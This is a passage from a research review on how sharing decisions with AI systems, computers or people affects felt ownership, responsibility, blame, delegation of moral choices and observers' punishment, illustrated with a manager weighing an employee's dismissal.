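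Kirchkamp and Strobel had predicted the opposite order, with people feeling more responsible when their partner was a computer than when it was a person. They reasoned that people would share less responsibility with a computer because it has no free will and can't consider consequences as a person can. Their abstract reports "no treatment effect on perceived responsibility or guilt", but for responsibility this is true only when comparing human and computer partners. Having a partner at all clearly changed how responsible people felt.

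Guilt didn't follow the same pattern. Compared with people who decided with another person, people who decided alone expected to feel 5.0 points guiltier about the selfish result, and people who decided with a computer expected to feel 0.9 points guiltier. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.37 and p = 0.87). The estimates are imprecise, so the experiment doesn't rule out that sharing a decision reduces guilt by a fair amount.

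The drop in responsibility is hard to explain as a loss of power to prevent harm, because any decider could guarantee the equal split by choosing it. The selfish result needed both deciders, so a person who chose the selfish option couldn't claim that the recipient would have lost out anyway. But choosing the selfish option no longer guaranteed the selfish result, which may have made some people feel less responsible.

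Deciders also rated their partner's responsibility. They rated a computer 15.1 points lower than a human partner, but rated their own responsibility about the same in both cases. People who shared the decision with a computer felt less responsible than people who decided alone, but they don't seem to have assigned all the responsibility they gave up to the computer.

The one exception to the similarity between partners was that people felt 18.7 points more responsible for the money the second decider received when a computer made that person's choice. This makes sense because the second decider then had no say, and the active decider was the only human who could affect how much they received.

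Selfish choices were least common among people who decided alone, more common among those who decided with a computer, and most common among those who decided with another person. But the differences were small and not statistically significant, so they provide little evidence about whether sharing a decision with a computer changes what people do.

### Owning work that an AI helped to produce

Bobby, Cozmo and the computer in Jena were simple programs that didn't produce ideas or text. Experiments with generative AI usually measure ownership instead of control. In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026) had 138 participants complete a writing task manually or with a GPT-based assistant. People who used the assistant felt less in control of the work, less invested in it and less familiar with it, and felt it reflected them less. They reported less ownership, which in turn made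 them feel less responsible.

Rose and colleagues found that ownership "fully mediates" the assistant's effect on responsibility, meaning that they found no remaining effect after accounting for the difference in ownership. This supports the explanation that people feel less responsible for the text because it feels less like theirs.

The experiment alone can't establish that explanation, because Rose and colleagues randomly assigned people to use the assistant but couldn't randomly assign them to feel ownership. Something else the assistant changed, such as how hard people worked, could have lowered both ratings. Overlap between the ownership and responsibility questions could also inflate the link.

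Freise and Moritz (2026), in *Support Or Substitution*, found a similar loss of ownership in problem-solving. They assigned 136 people to work without ChatGPT, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and extra guidance on writing prompts. Both ChatGPT groups performed better than the group without it but felt less ownership of their work. ChatGPT reduced time pressure but did not significantly change how mentally demanding people found the task, so it's not clear that they felt less ownership because they had thought less.

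Freise and Moritz describe their study as research in progress, and they report ownership, not responsibility. Their result is still a reason not to treat low ownership as a sign of bad work. A manager might feel that a chatbot's analysis of the timesheets isn't really hers, even if it is better than the one she would have written.

How much people contribute also affects ownership. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, had people write short stories themselves or write prompts of different lengths for an AI to turn into stories. People who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership, until the effect levelled off. Their comments suggested that they had thought more about the prompt and often added plot details. People may therefore feel less ownership of a text when an AI writes it all from one short instruction than when they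 direct the AI in detail.

These experiments compare working with an AI to working alone, so they can't show that AI in particular makes people feel a text is less their own. A human co-writer might have the same effect, or a stronger one.

### Evidence that an AI partner increases responsibility

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* by Nyilasy and colleagues. Its four studies gave a total of 1,801 participants scenarios in which a two-member loan team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a single slider.

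In the first study, 302 participants who imagined being on the team assigned themselves 47.8 points of responsibility when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague (p = 0.036). The difference was larger in the two later studies that also asked people to imagine being on the team (58.9 with an AI versus 48.5 with a colleague, and 55.6 versus 45.3). People who judged someone else's team also assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI. In one study, the difference appeared both for falsified financial information and for a filing error that only caused other staff extra work.

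These results count against the idea that people will use an AI as a scapegoat. With a human colleague, participants assigned themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility in all three first-person comparisons, even though the scenario gave no reason to blame the colleague more. With an AI, much of this self-favoring tendency disappeared, and participants assigned themselves more than half in two of the three comparisons.

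Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy, or how free each team member seems to be to choose what to do. People generally blame someone less for following orders than for acting on their own initiative. An AI works within instructions and limits that people set, so the human seems to be the one who could have questioned or overridden the result. On this account, the manager would feel that the chatbot only did what it was built to do, and that the choice to dismiss the employee was hers.

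The second study tested this explanation with 602 participants. They rated the human as having much more of the team's autonomy when the partner was an AI, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect on responsibility (5.3 of 12.2 points). Two other explanations had less support. Participants didn't feel that an AI partner threatened their self-worth significantly more than a human one. They thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this didn't explain how they divided responsibility.

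Other research supports the first step of the argument. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found that people attribute considerably less agency to artificial partners than to human ones. The second step, from autonomy to responsibility, is less well supported. Participants rated both on sliders with the same two team members at the ends, so those who tended to move the slider towards the human for one may have done the same for the other. They also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they might have adjusted their view of who was free to choose to fit the responsibility they had already assigned.

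The studies are also limited because participants only read a short description in which an audit had already blamed the team. They had not worked with an AI, made a loan decision or caused any harm, and they had no memory of what each member had contributed. Someone imagining this situation may report what a responsible employee ought to say, while a real employee facing disciplinary action might accept less of the blame. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated judgments, not behaviour such as reporting errors or accepting sanctions.

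They also didn't preregister the studies by publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Preregistration makes it harder to choose the analysis that gives the best result. Its absence matters most for the first study, where the effect was small and the p-value was just under the usual threshold of 0.05. It matters less for the later studies, because the same difference appeared repeatedly, with p-values below 0.001, and the researchers shared their data and code.

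### Alone, with an AI or with a person

One way to reconcile these findings is that people feel most responsible when they decide alone, less responsible with an AI, and least responsible with another person. People working with an AI would then feel less responsible in experiments that compare them with people working alone, and more responsible in experiments that compare them with people working with a colleague. The table shows the results relevant to this ordering.

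| Experiment | What participants rated | Alone | With a machine | With a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, experiment 1 | Own control, 1–100 | 68.7 | 63.5 | Not tested |
| Le and colleagues, experiment 2 | Own control, 1–100 | 71.6 | 62.0 | Not tested |
| Ciardo and colleagues, experiment 1 | Own control, 1–8 | 6.50 | 6.23 | Not tested |
| Rose and colleagues | Own responsibility for a text | Higher | Lower | Not tested |
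| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Own responsibility, 0–100, compared with having a human partner | 14.1 higher | 2.4 lower (not significant) | Reference |
| Nyilasy and colleagues, study 1 | Own share of responsibility, 0–100 | Not tested | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Nyilasy and colleagues, study 3 | Own share of responsibility, 0–100 | Not tested | 58.9 | 48.5 |

The first half of the ordering is well supported. In every experiment that made the comparison, people reported more control or responsibility alone than with a machine, although the experiments measured different things, such as control over a circle and responsibility for a text. The evidence for the second half, that people feel more responsible with a machine than with another person, comes almost entirely from the loan scenarios. In Jena, where people made real choices about money, they felt no more responsible with a computer than with a person,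 and the confidence interval makes an increase of more than about four points unlikely. In Ciardo's third experiment, people's sense of control also dropped by similar amounts with a robot and with a person.

The way that researchers asked about responsibility may explain the disagreement. Deciders in Jena rated themselves and their partner on separate sliders, whereas participants in the loan studies divided responsibility on a single one. Suppose that someone would feel 60 points of responsibility with either kind of partner, and would give a human partner 60 points but a computer only 45, about the gap that Kirchkamp and Strobel found. If the person has to express this as a share of the total, their own share is

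60 ÷ (60 + 60) = 50% with a human partner

60 ÷ (60 + 45) = 57% with a computer.

The person's share rises by seven points, the same as the difference in the first loan study, although they feel exactly as responsible as before. The 60s are invented, and the example assumes that people use the slider to compare two amounts. Kirchkamp and Strobel's data from Jena only partly support that assumption. The gap between deciders' ratings of themselves and of their partner wasn't significantly larger when the partner was a computer (p = 0.13), but recipients saw a larger gap between the two deciders when one was a computer.

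People who observe advice show a similar but much smaller tendency. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, they held AI advisers slightly less responsible than human ones, whether the advice was generous or selfish.

The simplest reading of these findings is that a machine partner lowers felt responsibility about as much as a human partner does, but people are less willing to hold the machine responsible. An AI could then leave a person with a larger share of the blame but feeling less answerable for the decision. This reading relies heavily on one experiment run in 2016, which had about 60 deciders in each version and used a computer that copied earlier players' choices. People might react differently to a system that can explain its choices.

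It's also uncertain how far any of this applies to a chatbot that only gives advice. It can't send the dismissal letter, so it has no more direct control over the outcome than Bobby had when it could only watch. But unlike Bobby, it influences the manager's reasons for the decision.

Interviews from *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggest that people may not experience an AI's influence as sharing a decision. The study looked at how people respond to the moral opinions of a human group or an AI. Some participants who faced a human group described pressure and anxiety about not fitting in. One participant who had seen an AI's reasoning said that it made the matter clearer and contained "something of a hint", but that the decision was theirs and "there was no one beside me".

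That participant may have used the AI's reasoning to reach their own view, or overlooked how much it had influenced them. A participant who had followed the human group also described the decision as their own, so the contrast with human partners isn't absolute.

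## Does a conversation that feels collaborative strengthen the effect?

Most of the machine partners in the experiments so far couldn't hold a conversation. A chatbot that writes "let's work through this together" seems much more like a colleague, so people might share more responsibility with it. No experiment found so far changes only how collaborative a conversation sounds and measures how responsible the user feels. The closest studies change several things at once or measure something else, and their results conflict. In one experiment, people who talked with an AI followed its wrong advice less often than people who only read its explanations, while in another they followed it more often.

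### What makes a conversation feel collaborative

At least six features of the manager's chat about the timesheets could make it feel like joint work. Each could plausibly raise or lower her sense of responsibility.

| Feature | Why she might feel less responsible | Why she might feel more responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | The conclusion emerges gradually, and she can't point to the moment she reached it | She has to give reasons as she goes |
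| "We" and "our" | The wording presents the conclusion as a joint one | It reminds her that only one of the two can sign the letter |
| A teammate label | She expects a teammate to answer for its own mistakes | She feels that she has to supervise it |
| Human-like wording | The chatbot seems to have intentions, so it seems able to share the blame | Explaining herself to an attentive listener makes her think harder |
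| Agreement | It feels like a second opinion | The chatbot only repeats her view, so the view is still hers |
| Text that both have edited | She can't tell which points were hers | She comes to think of the chatbot's points as hers |

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) describes joint agency as the feeling that "we did that together", rather than "I did that" or "you did that". A chatbot that writes "we" might create the shared identity that Obhi and Hall found missing with a computer, but this is a guess, since their study didn't vary the wording.

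There is some qualitative evidence about turn-taking. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) concludes that people and a human-like chatbot called Day jointly built up agency as they talked. When one participant told Day about their mother's cancer, Day suggested how the participant might have felt, and the participant thought Day was very good at working out people's points of view. A manager who similarly accepts a chatbot's account of her reasons may later find it hard to tell whether she or the chatbot thought of them first.

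Human-like wording could matter because it makes the chatbot seem like a companion to whom the user has no obligations. *Irresponsible Counselors* argues that users experience a language model as "someone" who listens without judging and whom they can cut off at will. A colleague who had helped the manager decide might ask her a week later how the employee took the news, but a chatbot usually won't. Another possibility is that a chatbot's social presence makes people trust it more and leave more of the critical thinking to it. Valentini and Ravarini (2026) plan to interview employees about this in *When trust reduces critical thinking*.

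Regular conversation with an AI may also make people feel more in charge. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study, found that daily chatbot users often credited the chatbot with increasing their personal agency. These perceived gains helped keep them using it, so people who felt they had lost agency may have stopped being daily users. Someone can also feel more capable in general while feeling less responsible for a particular decision.

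### A system designed to bring out disagreement

The best evidence that conversation can engage people comes from Deliberative AI, the system that Ma and colleagues built for *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*. They tested it on a task in which people predicted whether a US university would admit an applicant. For each applicant, the process had four steps:

1. The user sets a slider for each item in the applicant's profile, such as grades or recommendation letters, to show how much it raises or lowers the chance of admission. The sliders add up to an overall prediction. The AI's own sliders appear only after the user has submitted theirs.
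2. The system compares the two sets and points out any item on which they differ by about 15 percentage points.
3. The user and the AI discuss the differences. A language model writes the AI's replies, but it takes its facts from a separate statistical model and the data behind that model, such as how the applicant's grades compare with other applicants'.
4. The user can move their sliders, and the AI can change its view too.

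The AI's new view of an item is a weighted average of both sides' views:

new AI view = [(1 − U) × AI view + S × user view] ÷ (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the user's argument, both from 0 to 1. The language model scores the argument on nine criteria, such as clarity, evidence and logic. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to their chances, the user thinks they subtract 5, and U is 0.2. The AI's figure falls to 4 after a strong argument (S = 0.8), but only to 9.4 after a weak one (S = 0.2). The AI's figure can never move further from the user's, so the formula builds some agreement into every discussion.

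The study's 153 participants had all been admitted to a graduate programme. Each judged four applicants, chosen to be so difficult that the AI was right only about half the time. One group used Deliberative AI. A second group made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and the weight it gave each item, and could then revise their answer. A third group worked without AI.

| Result | Deliberative AI | AI prediction with explanation |
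|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | 32% | 29% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 23% | 51% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.47 | 5.52 |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

All of these differences were significant except the one for rejecting correct answers. People who worked alone were about as accurate as either group and took a median of 23 seconds per decision. Discussion also helped some people notice a bias. The AI added 11 points for applicants from the US and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia, and 15 of the 48 people who used Deliberative AI spotted a bias in its views.

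These results suggest that talking with an AI doesn't always make people leave the thinking to it. But the conversation itself may not have caused them. Only the Deliberative AI group had to judge every item before seeing the AI's view, and they spent seven times as long on each decision. A form with the same sliders and no chat might have worked just as well.

The gain in accuracy also depended on the AI giving poor advice. If people kept accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones at the rates in the table, Deliberative AI would lose its advantage once the AI was right about 86% of the time. That figure is rough, because the difference in how often people rejected correct answers could be due to chance.

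Ma and colleagues didn't ask people how responsible they felt. In open comments, five of the 48 people said that the AI's prompting reduced their agency, and five said that its changes of position made the process more collaborative. Others may have felt the same without mentioning it, but it's not clear that most people felt they and the AI were deciding together.

### Conversations that explain the AI's view

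*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. ("XAI" is explainable AI, which tries to show why a model made a prediction.) In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications each, first alone and then with a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the recommendation. Another could look up explanations on a dashboard. Two groups got explanations through a chat in which they picked questions from buttons, and the last group typed their own questions to a GPT-4 assistant.

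According to the abstract, conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but neither improved significantly in the tests. The GPT-4 group was significantly worse than the other groups given explanations at identifying which features of an application most influenced the AI.

Overreliance differed more between groups. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, those who saw only the recommendation kept their own answer 57% of the time. This fell to 29% with the dashboard, 23% and 26% with the button chats, and 11% with GPT-4. Most of the drop therefore came from adding explanations, whatever their form. Only the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the dashboard group. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 67% in every group, with no significant differences.

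He and colleagues suspect that fluent explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the AI. That would explain the overreliance without any change in felt responsibility, which the study didn't measure. They added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the study, so that group's results need to be replicated.

The two experiments may have had different results because Deliberative AI asked users to defend their own views, whereas the loan assistants answered questions about the AI's views. One of the button chats fits this explanation less well, since it compared the AI's reasoning with the three factors the user had relied on and still did no better than the plainer chat. But it never asked users to argue, and nothing they said could change the recommendation. If the difference does come from users giving reasons, a chatbot that fluently explains why the timesheets look fraudulent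 could leave the manager more certain and less careful, while one that asks what she makes of them could leave her less certain and more careful.

In a smaller experiment, conversation made no measurable difference. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) had 42 people predict bike rentals using a model trained on too little data so that it would make systematic mistakes. While learning the task, half could question a language model and half could consult a fixed list of questions and answers. They then made new predictions without the chat or the list. Their average error was 101 rentals after the chat and 98 after the list, compared with 121 for the rental model alone. The chat group found 34% of the rental model's weak spots and correctly answered 50% of the questions about how it worked, compared with 31% and 47% for the list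 group.

None of these differences between the groups was significant. Participants made only modest use of either kind of help, and there were so few participants that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Kruschel and colleagues also asked about trust but left those results for later work.

### Tools, teammates and employees

Organisations can also make an AI seem like a partner through what they call it. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 HR and finance managers. 31% said their leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

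Of the studies found, their experiment comes closest to testing collaborative framing. In it, 813 of these managers reviewed the same documents, which contained deliberate errors. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and some that a human employee called Alex had. They then divided 100 points of accountability for the documents, mainly between themselves, their team, their organisation's leadership and the AI.

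On average, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool did not significantly change the share managers assigned themselves. Managers in the tool group assigned themselves 59 points, and the employee label lowered this by less than two. But among managers whose employers already put AI agents on their organisation charts, the label lowered their own share by about 9 points, from an average of 51, and raised the AI's share by about 8. These managers also scored 16% lower on finding the errors and were 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another review.

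This warning applies to a particular kind of workplace, and it is fairly tentative even there. If the proportion of managers from such workplaces was the same as in the survey, the subgroup had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. In the tool version, the manager had only recently started using the AI and had used it herself, while in the employee version, ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had drafted the documents. A manager who reads that she used the tool herself has a good reason to accept more of the accountability.

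BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports the 9-point drop as a finding from more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning that it came from one subgroup. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* identifies the subgroup and adds an example from an organisation that calls its AI agent Kevin, where people ask why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong.

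*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers of AI systems at three large technology companies. The interviewees were generally comfortable with a language model as a tool but hesitated when it seemed more like a teammate. One said that once it feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". They still liked a teammate for brainstorming, as long as the final reasoning was clearly their own.

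Unclear ownership seems to have made these teams more careful. They narrowed the model's task, added reviews, or gave up on using the model. But they expected to have to justify the system to their organisation, and a manager alone with a chatbot might not feel the same pressure.

Other evidence also suggests that working in a team doesn't have to dilute responsibility. In the loan scenarios of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, people accepted about half of the responsibility or more even though the AI was described as a teammate. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) compared people who programmed with an AI alone and people who also had a human partner. AI-generated code made up an estimated 23% of the work for people without a partner, though this figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 4% to 67%), and just over 1% for people with one. Participants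 with a partner also felt more responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them, especially when the two shared one AI. However, a human partner can notice that you don't understand your own code, and making a chatbot friendlier or having it write "we" doesn't reproduce that.

### Wording that presents the AI as an agent

Small changes in grammar can also make an AI seem more like someone who acts. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. In one version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice and "made an error". In the other, a company had designed it to give accurate advice, and it generated a dangerous recommendation. The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the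 company and the patients from 1 to 100.

Petersen and Almor report that the first version increased blame for the AI among students with little experience of AI, and reduced blame for the company. The averages hardly show this. The AI received 49.9 points in the first version and 49.1 in the second. The company received 72.1 and 69.3, so its average blame was higher in the first version, not lower. Petersen and Almor argue that the averages are misleading because many ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100, and they rely instead on a statistical model that accounts for experience. That is reasonable, but an effect that appears only in the model, with p-values of about 0.03, is weak evidence.

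The patients' role was most like the manager's, because they took the advice. The wording had no detectable effect on how much students blamed them. Even if agentive language shifts blame between an AI and its makers, there was no sign in this experiment that it reduces blame on the user. The students were also judging as onlookers, and the patients might have judged themselves differently.

### Losing track of whose idea it was

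Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember which ideas were their own after working with an AI. Each of 184 participants worked on 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, with a sentence written about each idea. Participants came up with half of the ideas and wrote half of the sentences themselves, and a chatbot supplied the rest, in every combination. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether each idea and each sentence had come from them or from working with the AI.

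| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about who had the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| AI | AI | 79% |
| Participant | AI | 64% |
| AI | Participant | 38% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so 38% means people usually claimed the AI's idea as their own when they had put it into words themselves. They also overestimated the share of ideas they had attributed correctly, by 12 percentage points.

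Part of this may be inference instead of memory. The test showed people only the sentence, so someone who recognised their own writing could easily have assumed the idea was theirs too. The method was also more rigid than a real discussion, because participants had to paste the AI's text and could only delete parts of it.

Blurred contributions don't necessarily make people feel less responsible. If the chatbot suggests that the timesheets show a deliberate pattern and the manager writes this into the dismissal letter in her own words, she may later remember the point as hers and feel more responsible for it. If the chatbot writes up her own suspicion, she may later credit the chatbot with part of the idea. Zindulka and colleagues measured memory and didn't ask about responsibility. A memory error that develops over a week would come too late to affect how carefully she checked the evidence,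 though it could affect what she tells a tribunal.

Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that the origin of an idea matters less than whether anyone can stand behind it. Human and AI contributions can become hard to separate, which Ye calls "contribution dissolution." This can lead to "unowned judgment," where an AI shapes a consequential judgment that no person or institution is prepared to answer for. In peer review, for example, reviewers own an AI's criticism of a paper if they check it and agree with it before adopting it, but they don't own an objection they can't explain, even if they typed every word.

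This position paper reports no experiment, but it separates two easily confused problems, forgetting who contributed an idea and being unable to defend a conclusion. The manager could forget who first raised the point about the pattern and still be able to explain why no innocent explanation fits, or she could have a perfect record of the chat and be unable to defend its conclusion. Ye's other example, journalism, suggests why such records may be hard to get. Journalists in Chinese newsrooms often hid their use of AI from colleagues, who might see it as laziness or poor editorial care.

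### What a direct test would have to separate

In each of the studies that come closest, something besides the tone of the conversation could explain the result.

| Study | Main comparison | What else could explain the result | What it measured about responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Discussion or a fixed explanation | Judging each item first, and spending more time | Nothing |
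| He and colleagues | Chat or dashboard | More fluent and persuasive explanations | Nothing |
| Wiles and colleagues | "AI employee" or "AI tool" | Whether the manager had used the AI herself | Shares of accountability |
| Petersen and Almor | AI as agent or instrument | Words that imply intentions, such as "tried" | Onlookers' blame |
| *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* | AI or human teammate | Beliefs about how free each one is to choose | Own share, in an imagined case |

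A direct test would give everyone the same facts and suggestions in the same order. The chatbot would write "our reading of the timesheets" to one group and "this reading of the timesheets" to the other. Participants would rate how responsible they felt before they decided, and researchers would record whether participants checked the evidence.

It is hard to make a chatbot sound more collaborative without changing anything else. Replacing "you should ring HR" with "we should ring HR" also changes the advice, because it is no longer clear who will make the call. Telling a language model to sound collaborative might also make it agree more (sycophancy) or write longer replies. Researchers would probably have to script the chatbot's side of the conversation, which would make it less like the forty minutes of argument they want to understand.

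## Do people use AI advice to escape moral blame, and does it work?

Rumman Chowdhury, who has led AI ethics teams at Twitter and Accenture, coined the phrase "moral outsourcing" in a TEDx talk around 2018. She has since used it in slightly different ways. In SiliconANGLE's (2019) report, it means that people feel like cogs in a machine and pass responsibility on to the whole, which is close to ordinary diffusion of responsibility. In P&G Signal's *human intelligence at the core* (2023), she connected it with the habit of attributing humanity to technology. In 2026, on the podcast Future Around & Find Out, she criticised executives who use AI to deflect blame for decisions that people made, such as layoffs.

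People may use AI advice to escape blame and still be blamed. A manager who dismisses an employee might want the chatbot to take some of the blame, and might feel relieved when it agrees with her, but her colleagues could still blame her as much as if she had never consulted it. Most experiments test only whether people want to share the blame, whether they feel relieved, or whether others blame them less, so a result about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

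### Handing a moral choice to a machine

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 participants in total to test whether people want to escape moral blame. Participants chose between two donations. By default, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child, but they could instead send $7 to a charity that would give vitamin A to seven children. They could also hand over the choice, some to another participant and others to an AI, and never learn the result. For participants whose choices were real, the researchers paid out about one donation in ten.

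More people delegated the choice when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to a person. In the first experiment, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the US, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person.

The second experiment also compared real donations with hypothetical ones. When the donation was real, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Hüholt and Szech suggest that an AI provides a better excuse because people can tell themselves it would choose better, whereas asking a stranger to make a moral choice looks like avoiding it. Participants who could delegate to the AI did rate its moral abilities higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5, against 2.63). Those who could delegate only to a person rated the AI 2.47 in both cases.

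The reasons people gave in the first experiment make the wish to escape responsibility look less important. The reported percentages imply that 68 people delegated to the AI, of whom 30 said it would decide better and 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, one expected a better decision and 12 wanted to hand over responsibility. About the same number wanted to escape responsibility in each case, and more people chose the AI mainly because they thought it would decide well.

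Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief is partly self-serving. The AI was trained to imitate participants who had made the choice themselves, though nobody who delegated knew this at the time. But people can overrate an AI without looking for an excuse, and the increase in ratings was small.

The second experiment also provided some evidence that delegating relieved people of felt responsibility. People who delegated rated their responsibility about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale, and a further 0.24 points lower if they had delegated to the AI. However, people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. The donation didn't affect participants' own pay, and nobody was going to confront them about it, so any relief was from a private feeling of responsibility.

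In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT make the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave the recipient significantly less. A control group could use an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, which helps separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of acting at a distance.

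Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and Tontrup and Sprigman found that those with generous inclinations were more likely to do so than selfish participants. They argue that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more to gain from an excuse. People who assigned more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it.

Machines can also make it easier for people to cheat without explicitly asking for anything dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct machines to do tasks where cheating paid, such as reporting die rolls. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, 95% of people were honest when no machine was involved. The share fell to about 75% when they wrote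 rules for the machine, and to about half when they chose the data to train it. When they only had to set a goal, over 84% cheated.

*Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, attributes the cheating to the plausible deniability people get from setting a goal such as "maximize profit". But vague goals can't explain all of the cheating. About 25% of people who wrote explicit rules still cheated, five times the rate without a machine, even though they knew exactly what they were asking for.

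### When the AI advises and the person acts

In all of these experiments, the machine made the choice or carried it out, whereas a person who gets advice from a chatbot still does both. The manager has to sign a letter dismissing a particular employee, so she can't avoid learning the outcome or leave the details vague, and her remaining excuse is that the chatbot recommended it.

People may still use advice to avoid making a hard choice themselves. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice can change moral judgments even when it comes without reasons. This could be because some people want an answer more than an argument, but they might also assume that the chatbot has good reasons it hasn't given.

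An AI may be less attractive as an adviser than as a delegate. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* cites a study by Aschauer and colleagues in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. This makes sense if they expected to justify the decision later, because a colleague, unlike an algorithm, can be questioned about the advice. The same article cites earlier research in which people felt they shared responsibility as much with AI advisers as with human ones. So there is little sign that AI advice brings more relief from responsibility than a colleague's.

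### How observers punish people who followed advice

The punishment experiment in that article, by Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, tested whether observers accept advice as an excuse. Decision-makers could keep 100 points and give a climate charity nothing, or keep 60 and give it 40. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or from a person. Another 633 people judged the possible combinations of advice and choice. For each combination, they could spend up to 20 of their own 70 points on punishment, and the decision-maker lost three points for every point spent. The researchers paid out a random selection of these judgments.

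| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| AI recommended the selfish option | 4.33 |
| Person recommended the selfish option | 4.35 |
| AI recommended the generous option | 6.03 |
| Person recommended the generous option | 6.21 |

Selfish advice from either an AI or a person reduced the decision-maker's punishment by about a fifth, or about three points, worth 13 pence. But people who ignored generous advice received more punishment than people who had no advice. If the manager's chat log shows that she dismissed an innocent explanation suggested by the chatbot, mentioning the chatbot could make her look worse.

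The same observers held AI advisers slightly less responsible than human ones, but Leib and colleagues suggest the difference may have been too small for people to pay to act on it. People also had to consider the adviser when using the responsibility slider, whereas the punishment question concerned only the decision-maker. People who never punished anyone divided responsibility much as the others did, so the mismatch between responsibility ratings and punishment doesn't seem to come from participants who were unwilling to pay to punish anyone.

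The observers knew which option the advice recommended but didn't read the advice itself. In a real dispute, colleagues might be more forgiving if the chatbot's argument was persuasive, or less forgiving if it was obviously poor.

Other research suggests that AI and human advice offer similar protection from blame. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) describes scenarios about biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. AI input reduced the responsibility participants assigned to the human decision-maker to about the same level as input from a human adviser, even though they expected the AI to be less accurate.

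### Blaming something that people call a tool

Observers can hold an AI partly responsible even when they see it as a tool. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose AI assistant was either active or inactive, and rated how responsible each was on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower and the assistant's 47 points higher when the assistant was active than when it was inactive. Participants still described the assistant as a tool. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or only made the steering wheel vibrate.

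This gave the driver limited protection, since the driver's rating after a crash with the assistant active was still 68 points higher than the assistant's. When the driver avoided a crash, the assistant's rating was 86 points higher than after a crash, which put it about level with the driver's. An AI adviser may therefore be given more of the credit for a good decision than of the blame for a bad one, the opposite of what someone looking for a scapegoat would want.

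In a follow-up with 194 people, the driver had an ordinary warning system without AI. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI but not with an ordinary tool. The evidence for this is good when it comes to the device's own responsibility, because participants did not hold the ordinary system more responsible when it was active.

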